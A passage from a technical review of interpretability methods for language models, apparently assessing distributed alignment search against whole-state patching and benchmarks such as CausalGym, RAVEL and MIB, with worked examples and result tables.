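The comparison suits only tasks where the answer is the source's own next token. In the two-neuron network and in hierarchical equality, a correct direction should sometimes have an effect that copying the whole state does not. The same is true of the RAVEL benchmark pairs that require an intervention to change one attribute and leave the others alone. Tanyel and Ayvaz use only tasks where the whole source state should produce the answer.

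### Complete and partial sites

A site is complete if everything that distinguishes the two inputs must pass through it, so G equals the total effect T there. The readout is complete, and so is the set of all positions in one layer if each block of the network uses only the output of the block before it. A learned effect above T at a complete site is larger than the effect the network produces on the source input.

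At a partial site, such as a single position in a middle layer, G is often much smaller than T, but it is sometimes larger. When Tanyel and Ayvaz copied the states at the adjective and the verb of a film review in Pythia-410m, the effect was 120.3% of T at layer 14 and 121.7% at layer 15. The patched run mixes states from two sentences, and this mixture favours the answer more strongly than the source sentence does. The learned effect at a partial site should therefore be compared with the measured G, not T.

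### Giving the site its best context

G can understate a site's importance if its effect depends on another site. Suppose patching only the verb of a review moves the output by 0.1 T, patching only the adjective moves it by 0.3 T, and patching both moves it by 0.7 T. Patching the verb therefore adds 0.4 T when the adjective is also patched, four times its effect alone.

Tanyel and Ayvaz allow for this with G\*, the effect of whole-state patching in the site's best context. For a site s, they compare G(s) with

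G(s and r together) − G(r),

where r is one other region of the sentence in the same layer. They choose the context with the largest value on the training pairs and then measure G\* on the test pairs. In the example, G\* would be 0.4 T.

G\* is harder for a learned direction to exceed than G, but it copies the state only at the last token of a region and adds at most one other region. If the network depends on three regions together, or on an earlier token of a long region, G\* misses part of what the site contributes.

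### The route test

The test compares the learned effect, written e, with G\*. It works for a direction from any method.

1. Run the base and source inputs without a patch to obtain T.
2. Patch along the learned direction at the site and measure e.
3. Choose the site's best context on the training pairs.
4. Measure G\* in that context on the test pairs.
5. Repeat the patch from step 2 with attention frozen.
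6. Calculate 95% intervals by resampling the test pairs, always keeping a pair and its reverse together. They cover e, G\*, e − G\*, e/G\* and the share of e that freezing removes.

Attention is the part of a transformer that moves information between positions. Each attention head gives every position a weight and collects information from the positions in proportion to those weights. In step 5, researchers hold all these weights at their base-run values in the site's layer and every later layer. The patch can still change the information a head collects from the site, but not how much weight the head gives the site.

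The intervals lead to one of three verdicts.

| Result | Verdict | What to report |
|---|---|---|
| The interval for G\* lies above zero | The network passes an effect through the site | e/G\*, with an excess if its interval lies above 1 |
| The interval for G\* does not lie above zero, but those for e and e − G\* do | The learned effect is off-route | e, the upper bound for G\* and the share that freezing removes |
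| Neither of these | No evidence that the network uses the site | e and G\* with their intervals |

A ratio below 1 is not evidence against the method, because e comes from the site alone while G\* may include a second region. Steps 2, 4 and 5 need at most five patched runs per test pair and no gradients. Choosing the context takes more runs, but neighbouring sites in the same layer can share them.

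For published results, Tanyel and Ayvaz recommend measuring G\*, then reporting e/G\* and attributing any excess to the direction that the objective selected. If G\* is not clearly above zero, they advise against treating e as evidence that the network uses the site. In every case, they also recommend reporting e with attention frozen.

### "Cherished" at layer 10

A worked example uses Qwen2.5-0.5B and the prompt "I thought this movie was sweet, I cherished it. Conclusion: This movie is". The source has a negative adjective and verb, so the answer is "terrible" and the foil is "great". In half the test pairs, the prompt is negative and the source is positive.

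At "cherished" in layer 10, patching along the direction that DAS learned with cross-entropy has an effect of 0.86 T, but copying the whole state has an effect of only 0.09 T. Judged by the learned effect alone, the verb at layer 10 would appear to carry most of the sentiment. G\* is 0.102 T, so the learned effect is 8.5 times G\*, with an interval from 7.8 to 9.3. Freezing attention reduces the learned effect to 0.09 T, so 89% of it depends on changes in the attention weights.

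The table gives the result for this site and five others. The last row comes from a different template, "I heard the doctor use the word vaccination and I felt very". All effects are multiples of T.

| Site | e | G\* | e/G\* | e with attention frozen | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "sweet", layer 2 | 0.31 | 0.50 | 0.62 | 0.30 | Below G\* |
| "sweet", layer 8 | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.97 | 0.44 | No clear excess |
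| "cherished", layer 10 | 0.86 | 0.102 | 8.5 | 0.09 | Excess, mostly through attention |
| Readout | 2.98 | 1 | 2.98 | 2.98 | Excess, not through attention |
| "I", layer 16 | 0.048 | At most 0.0004 | – | 0.006 | Off-route, mostly through attention |
| "very", layer 12 | 0.49 | At most 0.042 | – | 0.43 | Off-route, little through attention |

"Cherished" at layer 10 looks more important than "sweet" at layer 8 when only their learned effects are compared, but "sweet" matters about five times as much when measured by G\*. Freezing makes no difference at the readout because no attention comes after it.

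The average of 0.86 T also combines two halves of the test that gave different results. Tanyel and Ayvaz looked at one of the three trained directions separately. Patching along it raised the last word's attention to the verb when the source was negative, but when the source was positive it lowered this attention and moved the output by only 0.03 T. Nearly all of that direction's effect therefore came from the half of the pairs with negative sources.

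### How a patch can raise attention

An attention head gives each position a score before it assigns weights, and a higher score leads to a larger weight. Let a be the gradient of the site's score with respect to its state, and let Δ be the source state minus the base state. To first order, copying the whole state changes the score by a·Δ, while patching along a direction d changes it by (a·d)(d·Δ).

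This has the same form as a patch's effect on the output, with a in place of the output's gradient. If a and Δ are at right angles, copying the whole state leaves the score unchanged, but patching along the direction halfway between them raises it by ½|a||Δ|. For example, if the site has 1% of a head's attention in the base run and |a||Δ| is 10, the score rises by 5. If the other positions' scores stay the same, the site's weight rises to 60%, so the head now gets most of its information from a position that would otherwise have had very little weight.

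The formula applies to the first block after the site. In the "cherished" example with a negative source, no head's attention to the verb rises by more than 0.02 in that block, and the large increases come later. Across the maps of six small models, excluding indirect-object tasks, the largest rise was in the first block at 36% to 66% of sites before the last position, depending on the model. The formula shows how a learned direction can raise attention, but it predicted where effects run through attention no better than simple measures such as the size of Δ.

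### Results in six small models

Tanyel and Ayvaz ran the comparison on 78 tasks in six models with 124 million to 1 billion parameters. They tested every region of the sentence at every second layer, along with the readout. They excluded eight task-model combinations that had too few test pairs or no clear total effect, which left 18,221 sites that the change in the input could reach.

| Cross-entropy DAS | Number of sites | Share |
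|---|---|---|
| Effect significantly above G | 16,489 | 90% |
| Effect significantly above G\* | 15,998 | 88% |
| Off-route effect | 4,300 | 24% |

Where DAS exceeded G, the median excess was 0.14 T. Most off-route effects were smaller, with a median of 0.04 T and 90% below 0.43 T. Such small effects may matter little in one experiment, but a map that marks every significant site would include thousands through which the network passes no measurable effect. Between 51% and 64% of the total DAS effect across all sites was beyond G\*, depending on the model and how the effects were summed.

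These counts do not depend much on how the researchers chose the context for G\*. When they chose it using the test pairs, which can only raise G\*, DAS still exceeded G\* at 15,954 sites.

Freezing attention removed 58% of the summed excess over G but only 10% of the summed effect of whole-state patching. At the off-route sites, it removed 75% of the DAS effect. It removed a median of 57% to 72% of the DAS effect on tasks with words such as "any" and "ever" and on tasks with gaps, such as "I know what the uncle grabbed", but 16% to 26% on agreement tasks.

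A variable could be present at an off-route site while another feature in the same state cancels its effect. Copying the whole state would then do nothing, even if the direction had isolated something real. Tanyel and Ayvaz reply that the output receives only the net effect, which was close to zero at these sites. The net effect measures how much the site contributes to the output on these inputs, but it does not rule out two opposing signals, which is one way Wu and colleagues describe the units in Makelov and colleagues' toy network.

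The measurements inside the network cover only single directions. Like those at the readout, they come from base models and need independent replication. Four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters gave similar results on three tasks, with DAS above G at 1,322 of 1,352 sites. However, three tasks are too few for a statistical test across tasks.

### Aiming the loss at G

If the excess comes from the training objective, changing the objective's target should remove it at the same site. Tanyel and Ayvaz trained directions with two versions of the squared error, one targeting each pair's total effect and the other targeting the effect of whole-state patching on that pair. They then fitted a straight line relating G and the learned effect across all sites.

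The table gives the values on these lines for four sizes of G, calculated from the published slopes and intercepts. All values are multiples of T.

| G at the site | Cross-entropy | Squared error aimed at T | Squared error aimed at G |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.22 | 0.21 | 0.00 |
| 0.1 | 0.37 | 0.29 | 0.09 |
| 0.5 | 0.95 | 0.61 | 0.46 |
| 1 | 1.68 | 1.01 | 0.91 |

Training a direction with the loss aimed at T produces an effect close to G only where G is close to T. Elsewhere, that loss rewards the direction for producing an effect that the site does not normally have. Training with the loss aimed at G produces an effect close to G at every size. This match is not a finding about the network, because G was the training target. But both versions used the same sites, rank and training pairs, so the match does show that a trained direction need not have an excess.

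Patching along an untrained direction can also have a larger effect than patching the whole state. Leaving out the indirect-object tasks, patching along the difference of means had 0.88 times the summed effect of whole-state patching, and patching along the average gradient of the output had 0.93 times. Patching along the direction halfway between these two had 2.11 times the effect.

Inside the network, replacing cross-entropy with a loss that imitates the source run is not enough to prevent off-route effects. G\* was not clearly above zero at 4,630 sites. Cross-entropy produced off-route effects at 4,300 of these sites, squared error with T as its target did so at 4,354, and the CDAS loss did so at 3,720. Nearly all these effects were below T, so checking only whether an effect exceeds T would have missed nearly all of them.

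### CausalGym's ranking

Arora and colleagues included whole-state patching in the detailed results of CausalGym under the name "vanilla". It is the most expressive intervention in the benchmark because it copies every dimension, while the ranked methods copy only one. DAS still scored a median of 2.1 to 3.1 times as high as whole-state patching, depending on model size, and scored higher in 251 of 261 combinations of task and model size. The six other methods together scored higher than whole-state patching in only 112 of 1,740 comparisons.

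Two of the tasks show why the ratio matters. In one, the model completes "No consultant that has helped the taxi driver has" with "ever", but with "never" if the sentence begins with "The" instead of "No". The other task uses a similar sentence and a choice between "any" and "some". The effects are log odds ratios.

| Task | Model | Model's accuracy | DAS | Whole state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "ever" or "never" | Pythia-14m | 38% | 5.50 | 0.10 |
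| "ever" or "never" | Pythia-31m | 84% | 6.09 | 2.15 |
| "any" or "some" | Pythia-14m | 56% | 5.62 | 0.68 |
| "any" or "some" | Pythia-31m | 84% | 5.16 | 2.09 |

Pythia-14m does worse than chance on the first task and barely better than chance on the second. Whole-state patching has little effect in this model and a much larger effect in Pythia-31m, which can do both tasks. The DAS scores hardly differ between the two models, so they are almost no help in telling which model has learned the rule.

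The re-analysis also found an error in CausalGym's released code, which swaps the token positions of the base and the source. The swap makes no difference if the two sentences have the same number of tokens up to the end of the patched region, as in the two tasks above and eight others. On the remaining 19 tasks, the code reads the wrong token for 12% to 100% of the training pairs.

Tanyel and Ayvaz corrected the order and re-ran these 19 tasks in the five Pythia models with up to 410 million parameters. The median score for the difference of means rose from 0.58–0.78 to 0.96–0.98 times the whole-state score, and the probes reached 0.96–1.00 times. DAS still scored 1.9–3.7 times the whole-state score. The error made the difference of means and the probes look weaker than they are, but it does not explain why DAS scores higher than the whole state.

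CausalGym's selectivity scores, which subtract the effect on "dog" and "give", do not favour DAS as clearly. The median ratio of DAS's selectivity to that of whole-state patching ranged from 0.52 to 1.70 over the nine model sizes, and was above 1 only in the two smallest models. This comparison has the same weakness as the comparison with probes, because only DAS trains a new direction for the arbitrary words. In Pythia-31m, for example, whole-state patching has an average selectivity of 2.63, higher than its average effect of 2.44. Where selectivity exceeds the effect, the incidental effect on "dog" and "give" must be negative, and subtracting it raises the score.

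DAS could also score higher because it finds a better region of the sentence. To test this, Tanyel and Ayvaz rebuilt the maps in six models and measured G\* at the best region for DAS in each layer. DAS exceeded G\* there by 1.02 to 1.08 times the gap between the two methods' scores, so a better choice of region explains essentially none of the gap.

The comparison supports the maps more than the ranking. Arora and colleagues used DAS to trace how information about negation moves through Pythia-1b when the model predicts "any" or "some". Whole-state patching confirms the route, with its largest effect at "No" or "The" up to layer 3, at "that" in layer 4, at the auxiliary verb up to layer 8 and at the main verb from layer 9. But DAS also has an effect of 1.1 to 1.4 T at the first word from layer 6 to layer 8, where even G\* is at most 0.06 T. Freezing attention removes at least 97% of this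 DAS effect. Someone reading only the DAS map could conclude that the network still relies on the first word in these layers.

### The sentiment direction above 100%

The direction that Tigges and colleagues found in Pythia-1.4b scored 109.8% on film reviews. Their code patches it at every position of a layer, which is a complete site, so patching the whole state there would score exactly 100%. Taken at face value, the published score exceeds that by 9.8 points.

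Tanyel and Ayvaz re-ran the code on each of seven models from three random starting points. Their intervals account for the published method reporting only the best layer.

| Model | Score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 83.2% | 62.1% to 102.6% |
| Pythia-160m | 109.9% | 80.6% to 132.8% |
| Pythia-410m | 198.8% | 91.9% to 271.0% |
| Pythia-1b | 84.1% | 56.3% to 108.5% |
| Pythia-1.4b | 114.7% | 85.0% to 137.4% |
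| SmolLM2-360M | 124.9% | 81.8% to 160.3% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 79.0% | 69.5% to 87.3% |

No interval lies entirely above 100%, but 22 to 28 test prompts per model are too few to establish an excess as small as the published one. The result for Pythia-410m is doubtful because its interval includes 100% only due to a correction for small samples. Without the correction, the interval would run from 104.8% to 262.3%. The researchers also chose the type of interval after seeing the first result for this model.

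The experiment is also an imperfect test of whether the objective inflates the effect. The code trains the direction by patching it only at the adjective but scores it at every position, so training never rewards a larger effect at the site where it is measured. CausalGym provides better evidence of inflation because it trains and scores each direction at the same site.

### Why accuracy can hide an excess

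Interchange intervention accuracy counts a patch as a success if it makes the answer more likely than the foil by any margin. Suppose the log odds of the answer over the foil are −3 on the base input and the total effect is 5. Whole-state patching at a complete site raises the log odds to 2. Patching a direction with twice the effect raises them to 7, but both patches count as one success. At a partial site, whole-state patching might raise the log odds to −2.5 and patching the direction might raise them to −1. Both patches then count as failures, even though the direction has four times the effect.

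Accuracy can show that a learned intervention has a larger effect than whole-state patching when the log odds after whole-state patching are just short of the threshold. At the readout, whole-state patching reproduces the network's output on the source, so it has the same accuracy as the network. Its median accuracy was 93% to 97%, depending on the model, compared with 96% to 100% for cross-entropy DAS. DAS therefore produced the right answer on some pairs where the network would have got the source sentence wrong.

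Tanyel and Ayvaz found that DAS was significantly more accurate than whole-state patching in 555 of the 1,103 readout cases with an effect above T, and at 8,800 of the 16,489 internal sites with an effect above G. A study that reported only accuracy would have missed the excess in about half of each group. In 317 of the readout cases and at 322 of the internal sites, both methods got every pair right, so testing those pairs again could not reveal a difference in accuracy.

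### The size of an effect and the identity of the variable

Comparing e with G\* measures how much of a learned effect the network produces at a site, but does not show what the direction represents. Makelov and colleagues' residual-stream direction in GPT-2 has a larger effect than copying the whole state, although independent checks support the direction. The misleading direction in their toy network has exactly the same effect as copying the whole state, so it would pass this comparison.

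A direction trained to match G has the same limitation, because it could still respond to the plural -s ending instead of the subject's number.

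## Checking that the subspace carries only the claimed variable

Interventions on a subspace can produce every answer that a causal model predicts without revealing anything about the network's algorithm. In *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025) fine-tuned GPT-2 small to add three numbers, x, y and z, each from 1 to 10. They then used DAS to look for quantities such as x + y in its internal state. One of their causal models had the complete sum, x + y + z, as its only intermediate variable. This causal model had an IIA of 100% at every layer, including early ones where the network had not yet added anything.

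This causal model predicts only that the patched network will output the source's sum. A subspace can produce that output by copying all three numbers in an early layer or the finished answer in a late layer. Pîslar and colleagues call the causal model trivial because it does not specify the steps between input and output. The tasks in CausalGym have the same weakness, since the correct output is always the source's next token.

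Researchers therefore need tests that such subspaces would fail. They can check that other variables stay unchanged, that rival variables score lower at the same rank, and that DAS recovers the right variable in a network whose algorithm they know.

### Changing the continent but not the language

*RAVEL* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) introduces a benchmark to test whether patching the subspace for one variable leaves other variables unchanged. Suppose the base prompt is "Paris is in the continent of" and the source is "Tokyo is a large city". Patching the subspace for the continent should change the answer from "Europe" to "Asia". The same patch should not affect the answer to "People in Paris speak". If the model answers "Japanese", the subspace carries more than the continent.

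RAVEL covers cities, Nobel laureates, verbs, physical objects and occupations. It has 3,552 cities, each with a country, language, continent, time zone, latitude and longitude. It uses three scores:

- **Cause** is the share of prompts about the target attribute on which the answer changes to the source's value.
- **Isolate**, or Iso, is the share of prompts about the other attributes on which the base's answer stays the same.
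- **Disentangle** is the average of the two, ½(Cause + Iso).

The Entity split of the data tests on new cities with familiar prompt templates, and the Context split tests on new templates with familiar cities. Each split uses half the entities or templates for training, a quarter for development and a quarter for testing.

Huang and colleagues compared methods on Llama2-7B by patching the state at the last token of the entity's name. The table gives Disentangle scores, averaged over attributes and entity types.

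| Method | Entity split | Context split |
|---|---|---|
| Whole state | 40.5% | 39.5% |
| Principal component analysis | 39.5% | 39.1% |
| Sparse autoencoder | 48.6% | 46.8% |
| Adversarial linear probe | 48.8% | 50.9% |
| Trained selection of neurons | 52.2% | 49.8% |
| DAS | 56.5% | 57.3% |
| Multi-task DAS | 60.1% | 65.6% |

These scores are easier to judge against an intervention that does nothing. If the model answers all the unpatched prompts correctly, doing nothing scores 100% on Iso and close to 0% on Cause, for a Disentangle score of about 50%. An intervention that replaced Paris with Tokyo in every respect would also score about 50%, with Cause close to 100% and Iso close to 0%. DAS is only 6.5 points above this level on new entities. Huang and colleagues also report each method at the layer where it does best on the test data, so all the scores are probably somewhat too high.

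### Training a subspace to leave other attributes alone

Ordinary DAS training rewards only Cause. Multi-task DAS adds the cross-entropy loss on prompts about the other attributes, where the correct output is the base's value. This raised the Disentangle score by 3.6 points on new entities and by 8.3 on new templates. Part of the larger gain may come from memorised entities, because the Context split tests new templates on the same entities used in training. In early layers, multi-task DAS subspaces for a city's country failed to generalise to new cities, which is consistent with memorisation.

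A lookup of training cities would do nothing on new ones, so it would get a high Iso without raising Cause. Its average score could match those of several methods in the table, so researchers should look at Cause and Iso separately.

An answer–foil push is harder to detect. A push from "Europe" to "Asia" could leave "French" unchanged, because neither continent is a likely answer to a question about language. Iso is a stronger test when two attributes have the same possible answers, as latitude and longitude do. Multi-task DAS could not separate that pair or one other, country and language.

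A method may fail to separate two attributes because of how the network stores them. All five supervised methods in the study struggled with the same pairs despite their different objectives. Requiring an attribute to stay the same may also be wrong. If a network works out the continent from the country, changing France to Japan should also change the continent. RAVEL would count that change as an error, although the correct causal model predicts it.

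Cause generally rose and Iso fell as the subspace's rank increased from about 1% to about half of the available dimensions, as we would expect if larger subspaces carry more than one attribute. Multi-task DAS achieved high scores with about 4% of the dimensions. But its Iso scores are weaker evidence than they would be for ordinary DAS, because it was trained to achieve them. A stricter test would omit one attribute from training and check whether the intervention still leaves it unchanged.

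### When copying everything gives the wrong answer

*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) compares interpretability methods on indirect object identification, arithmetic and two sets of multiple-choice questions. One part of the benchmark tests whether methods can find a causal variable in a network's internal state. In the multiple-choice tasks, some source prompts change the answer labels or the order of the options.

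Suppose the variable is the position of the correct option, as in Muratore and Mathis's experiments, and the source uses different labels from the base. The patched network should output the base's label for the source's correct position, but copying the whole state near the output would copy the source's label too. An intervention that pushes the network towards a fixed label would also fail when tested on many such pairs.

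DAS did best in this part of the benchmark, while sparse autoencoder features were no better than ordinary neurons. This supports DAS as a method for finding subspaces that behave as a causal model predicts, but outranking other methods can't show that its subspaces carry only the claimed variable.

MIB also has a private test set, which makes it harder for researchers to tune their methods to the test. For indirect object identification, the private set uses names and objects that do not appear in the public training or test data, so a lookup of names from the public data would fail.

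### One carry and one digit

Addition allows a strict version of the same check, because changing a carry should often change only one digit of the answer. For example, 1123 + 2134 = 3257. An intervention that changes the carry into the tens column from 0 to 1 succeeds only if it changes the answer to 3267, leaving the other three digits the same.

Dalton used problems of this kind to test two post-training checkpoints of the seven-billion-parameter model Olmo-3-7B-Instruct. Besides the 1,024 training pairs and 64 test pairs, Dalton used 256 pairs to choose among four layers, two positions and three training seeds for Boundless DAS.

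| Measure | Early checkpoint | Final checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Dimensions in the subspace, out of 4,096 | 2,137 | 2,102 |
| Exact predicted answer, tuning pairs | 3.1% | 9.4% |
| Exact predicted answer, test pairs | 1.6% | 12.5% |
| Target digit changed, test pairs | 1.6% | 14.1% |
| All other digits preserved, test pairs | 62.5% | 90.3% |

A patch that did nothing would preserve the other digits every time, so the 90.3% doesn't show by itself that the patch works. At the early checkpoint, the patch disturbed other digits on more than a third of the pairs and made the intended change on only one. At the final checkpoint, it rarely changed the target digit, but it was fairly precise when it did, giving the exact predicted answer in eight of nine pairs.

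Neither a lookup nor a fixed push should pass this test, because the test problems are new and the target digit has to move up or down by one from its value in the base. But the failure doesn't show that the subspace had memorised its training pairs, because Dalton reports no scores on those pairs. Training may never have found a good fit.

Whole-state patching did no better than the DAS subspaces, though the comparison is not direct because the subspaces were at layer 7. Dalton replaced the layer-27 states of the eight tokens before the calculation, and this did not produce the predicted answer on any of 64 controlled pairs. The carry may be spread over more positions or layers than either intervention covered, or the model may not use carries the way the hypothesis assumes.

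### Rival variables at the same rank

A variable that passes these checks may still not be the best description of the subspace. To test this, researchers can train DAS on rival variables at the same rank, so that each intervention has roughly the same capacity to memorise. The comparison is most informative when the rival variables come from causal models that also solve the task perfectly, as Wu and colleagues' four models of the price task did.

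*Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics* (Sasaki, Kamoda and colleagues, 2026) does this with questions such as "Which is larger, 110 cm or 1.2 m?" Their preferred causal model has two variables, the difference between the logarithms of the numbers and the difference between the logarithms of the units. The first quantity is larger if the two differences sum to more than zero. A rival model converts both quantities to a common scale and compares them.

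To see how the predictions differ, suppose we copy one variable from a run on "3 km or 50 cm" and the other from a run on "7 cm or 4 cm".

| Causal model | Copied from "3 km or 50 cm" | Copied from "7 cm or 4 cm" | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Differences | Numbers: log 3 − log 50 = −1.22 | Units: 0 | Second quantity |
| Common scale | First quantity: 3 km | Second quantity: 4 cm | First quantity |

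The first quantity is larger in both sources, but the differences model predicts that the patched network will choose the second. A subspace that copied the answer from either source would therefore fail on this example.

Sasaki and colleagues gave each hypothesis 1,024 dimensions in total, divided equally among its variables.

| Variables | Number of variables | Dimensions for each |
|---|---|---|
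| Difference in numbers, difference in units | 2 | 512 |
| Both quantities on a common scale | 2 | 512 |
| Difference in numbers, each unit separately | 3 | 341 |
| Each number and each unit separately | 4 | 256 |

They trained on 20,000 examples and tested on 1,000 others, half of which should change the output, so chance was 50%. In Qwen3-4B-Base, the two differences had an IIA of 88% to 96% at four layers over three seeds. All three rivals scored above chance but below the two differences at every layer reported. The order was the same with total dimensions from 256 to 2,048.

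The common-scale model is the fairest comparison because it has the same number of variables. The models with three or four variables may score lower partly because each variable needs a separate source, so the patched state combines pieces of more runs.

The results support the two differences as variables, but they are weaker evidence for the paper's conclusion that the model relies on heuristics instead of exact conversion. The causal model in the DAS experiment adds the two differences exactly, which always gives the right answer. The evidence for heuristics comes mainly from regressions that predict the model's preferences without patching. On close comparisons, the signs of the two differences explained 76% of the variation in those preferences, while the exact margin between the quantities explained 2%.

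### When every rival scores well

DAS does not always rule out rival explanations. *A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs* tests three explanations of how a model picks a pronoun. Suppose a text refers to a technician as "they" and then to a customer as "she", and the next sentence is about the technician. A model that links each person to a pronoun should write "they", one that repeats the latest pronoun should write "she", and one that follows a stereotype might write "he".

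The study trained DAS for each explanation on three datasets. In Qwen2.5-7B, all nine combinations of explanation and dataset had an IIA of at least 82%, so success for one explanation was no evidence against the other two.

A transfer test was more selective. The researchers froze the subspaces from an earlier training run and tested each on all three datasets. On the dataset meant to isolate the latest pronoun, the latest-pronoun subspace scored 90% in Qwen, while the subspace for links between people and pronouns scored 32% and the one for stereotypes scored 39%. These last two subspaces tended to succeed and fail on the same datasets across models. The researchers conclude that they overlap, so a high score for either does not identify a separate mechanism.

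### Many algorithms for one small network

Even an exhaustive search can leave several explanations. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute "exclusive or", which is true if exactly one of two inputs is true. The network was small enough for them to try every group of neurons as a location for an algorithm's intermediate values.

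Méloux and colleagues tested two algorithms made of different logic gates and found 159 ways to match them to the network with 100% interchange intervention accuracy (IIA). Both algorithms had such matches, and the count excludes any match that only narrows the range of activations covered by another. They also searched in the other direction, starting from circuits, which are parts of the network that could do the whole task alone. They found 85 circuits with an average of 535.8 valid interpretations each, or about 45,500 in total.

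Across repeated searches, the median number of perfect matches rose from 8 to 3,700 as the hidden layers grew from two to five neurons. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one perfect match. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, up to about four gates.

These matches come from enumeration rather than DAS, so they do not depend on gradient descent fitting a direction to the desired outputs. They show that a perfect IIA need not identify a unique algorithm or location. Such ambiguity is especially likely here because the task has only four possible inputs, apart from added noise, and a lookup table could cover all four. Larger tasks have more inputs that can rule out explanations, and Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that their results may not carry over to language models.

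Several explanations may be equally useful to researchers who only want to predict or control the output. But a perfect score for one algorithm is not enough to show which steps the network takes.

### Reporting a partial fit

Most hypotheses about language models fit only some of the time. In the study of adding three numbers, DAS could find x, y and z separately up to layer 4, and only the complete sum at layer 11. Between those layers, x + y fitted better than y + z or x + z, but none fitted perfectly. Pîslar and colleagues point out that an IIA of 70% could mean that an explanation is mostly right or completely misleading.

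One proposal is to report two numbers, faithfulness and strength. Faithfulness is the IIA on the inputs that the explanation claims to cover. Strength is the share of all inputs that the explanation assigns to a non-trivial causal model. It assigns the rest to the trivial model, which always fits but explains nothing. It can also assign different inputs to different non-trivial models, for example if the network adds x and y first only for some numbers.

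Their method tests every pair of inputs in both directions, then builds the largest set of inputs it can for each causal model while keeping the IIA at or above a chosen threshold. On a logic task with 64 inputs, single causal models covered at most half of the inputs at an IIA of 100%, while one combination of models covered 75% and another 88%. At a threshold of 80%, every causal model covered all the inputs, so reporting only that result would have hidden the differences.

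The strength score can be misleadingly high for a subspace that has memorised some inputs, because the method selects the inputs on which the interventions work, and those are the inputs a lookup would handle well. Researchers could guard against this by choosing the covered inputs with one set of pairs and measuring the IIA on another.

### Networks with a known algorithm

In all these studies, researchers have to infer the algorithm from the same kind of evidence they want to check. They can avoid this by building or training a network to follow a particular algorithm, then testing whether a method recovers that algorithm.

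Mueller and colleagues trained a model to perform indirect object identification with a known circuit, so they could measure how well a method ranked the circuit's connections above the others. This tests methods for finding circuits, but it doesn't test whether DAS finds the right subspace. A test for DAS needs a variable at a known location and false hypotheses that the method should reject.

To see what such a test requires, suppose a network adds three numbers, x, y and z, by first computing x + y. Its hidden state is (x + y, z), and its output is the sum of the two coordinates. The false hypothesis is that it computes y + z first.

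With (1, 2, 3) as the base and (4, 7, 5) and (7, 4, 5) as two sources, the false hypothesis predicts outputs of 1 + 7 + 5 = 13 and 1 + 4 + 5 = 10. But both sources have the hidden state (11, 5), so any patch must give the same output for both. Even an unrestricted alignment map would fail, because the network has lost the information that the hypothesis requires.

Now suppose the state is (x + y, z, y, 0), with an unused copy of y and a dormant fourth coordinate. The output is the first coordinate plus the second, plus twice the fourth. The network still computes x + y first and gives the same outputs as before. A patch along (0, 1, 1, 1)/√3 now changes the output by exactly the sum of the differences in y and z, as the false hypothesis predicts.

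| Source | Prediction if x + y comes first | Patch along the first coordinate | Prediction if y + z comes first | Patch along (0, 1, 1, 1)/√3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (4, 7, 5) | 14 | 14 | 13 | 13 |
| (7, 4, 5) | 14 | 14 | 10 | 10 |

Both hypotheses now have an IIA of 100% at rank one and would keep it on any new numbers. Neither uses a lookup or a fixed push. The false hypothesis succeeds through a hidden pathway like the one Makelov and colleagues describe, so comparing rivals at the same rank would not expose it. The learned direction is at right angles to the known location, so comparing those two would reveal the problem. The same comparison could also expose a lookup or an answer–foil push that scored well on the outputs.

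Testing DAS on a known network without unused information or dormant directions can therefore make it look more reliable than it is. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* adds hidden pathways to real models, which makes the test closer in difficulty to an ordinary language model. Even then, good results on planted mechanisms would carry over to the mechanisms that networks learn by themselves only if the two are similar enough.
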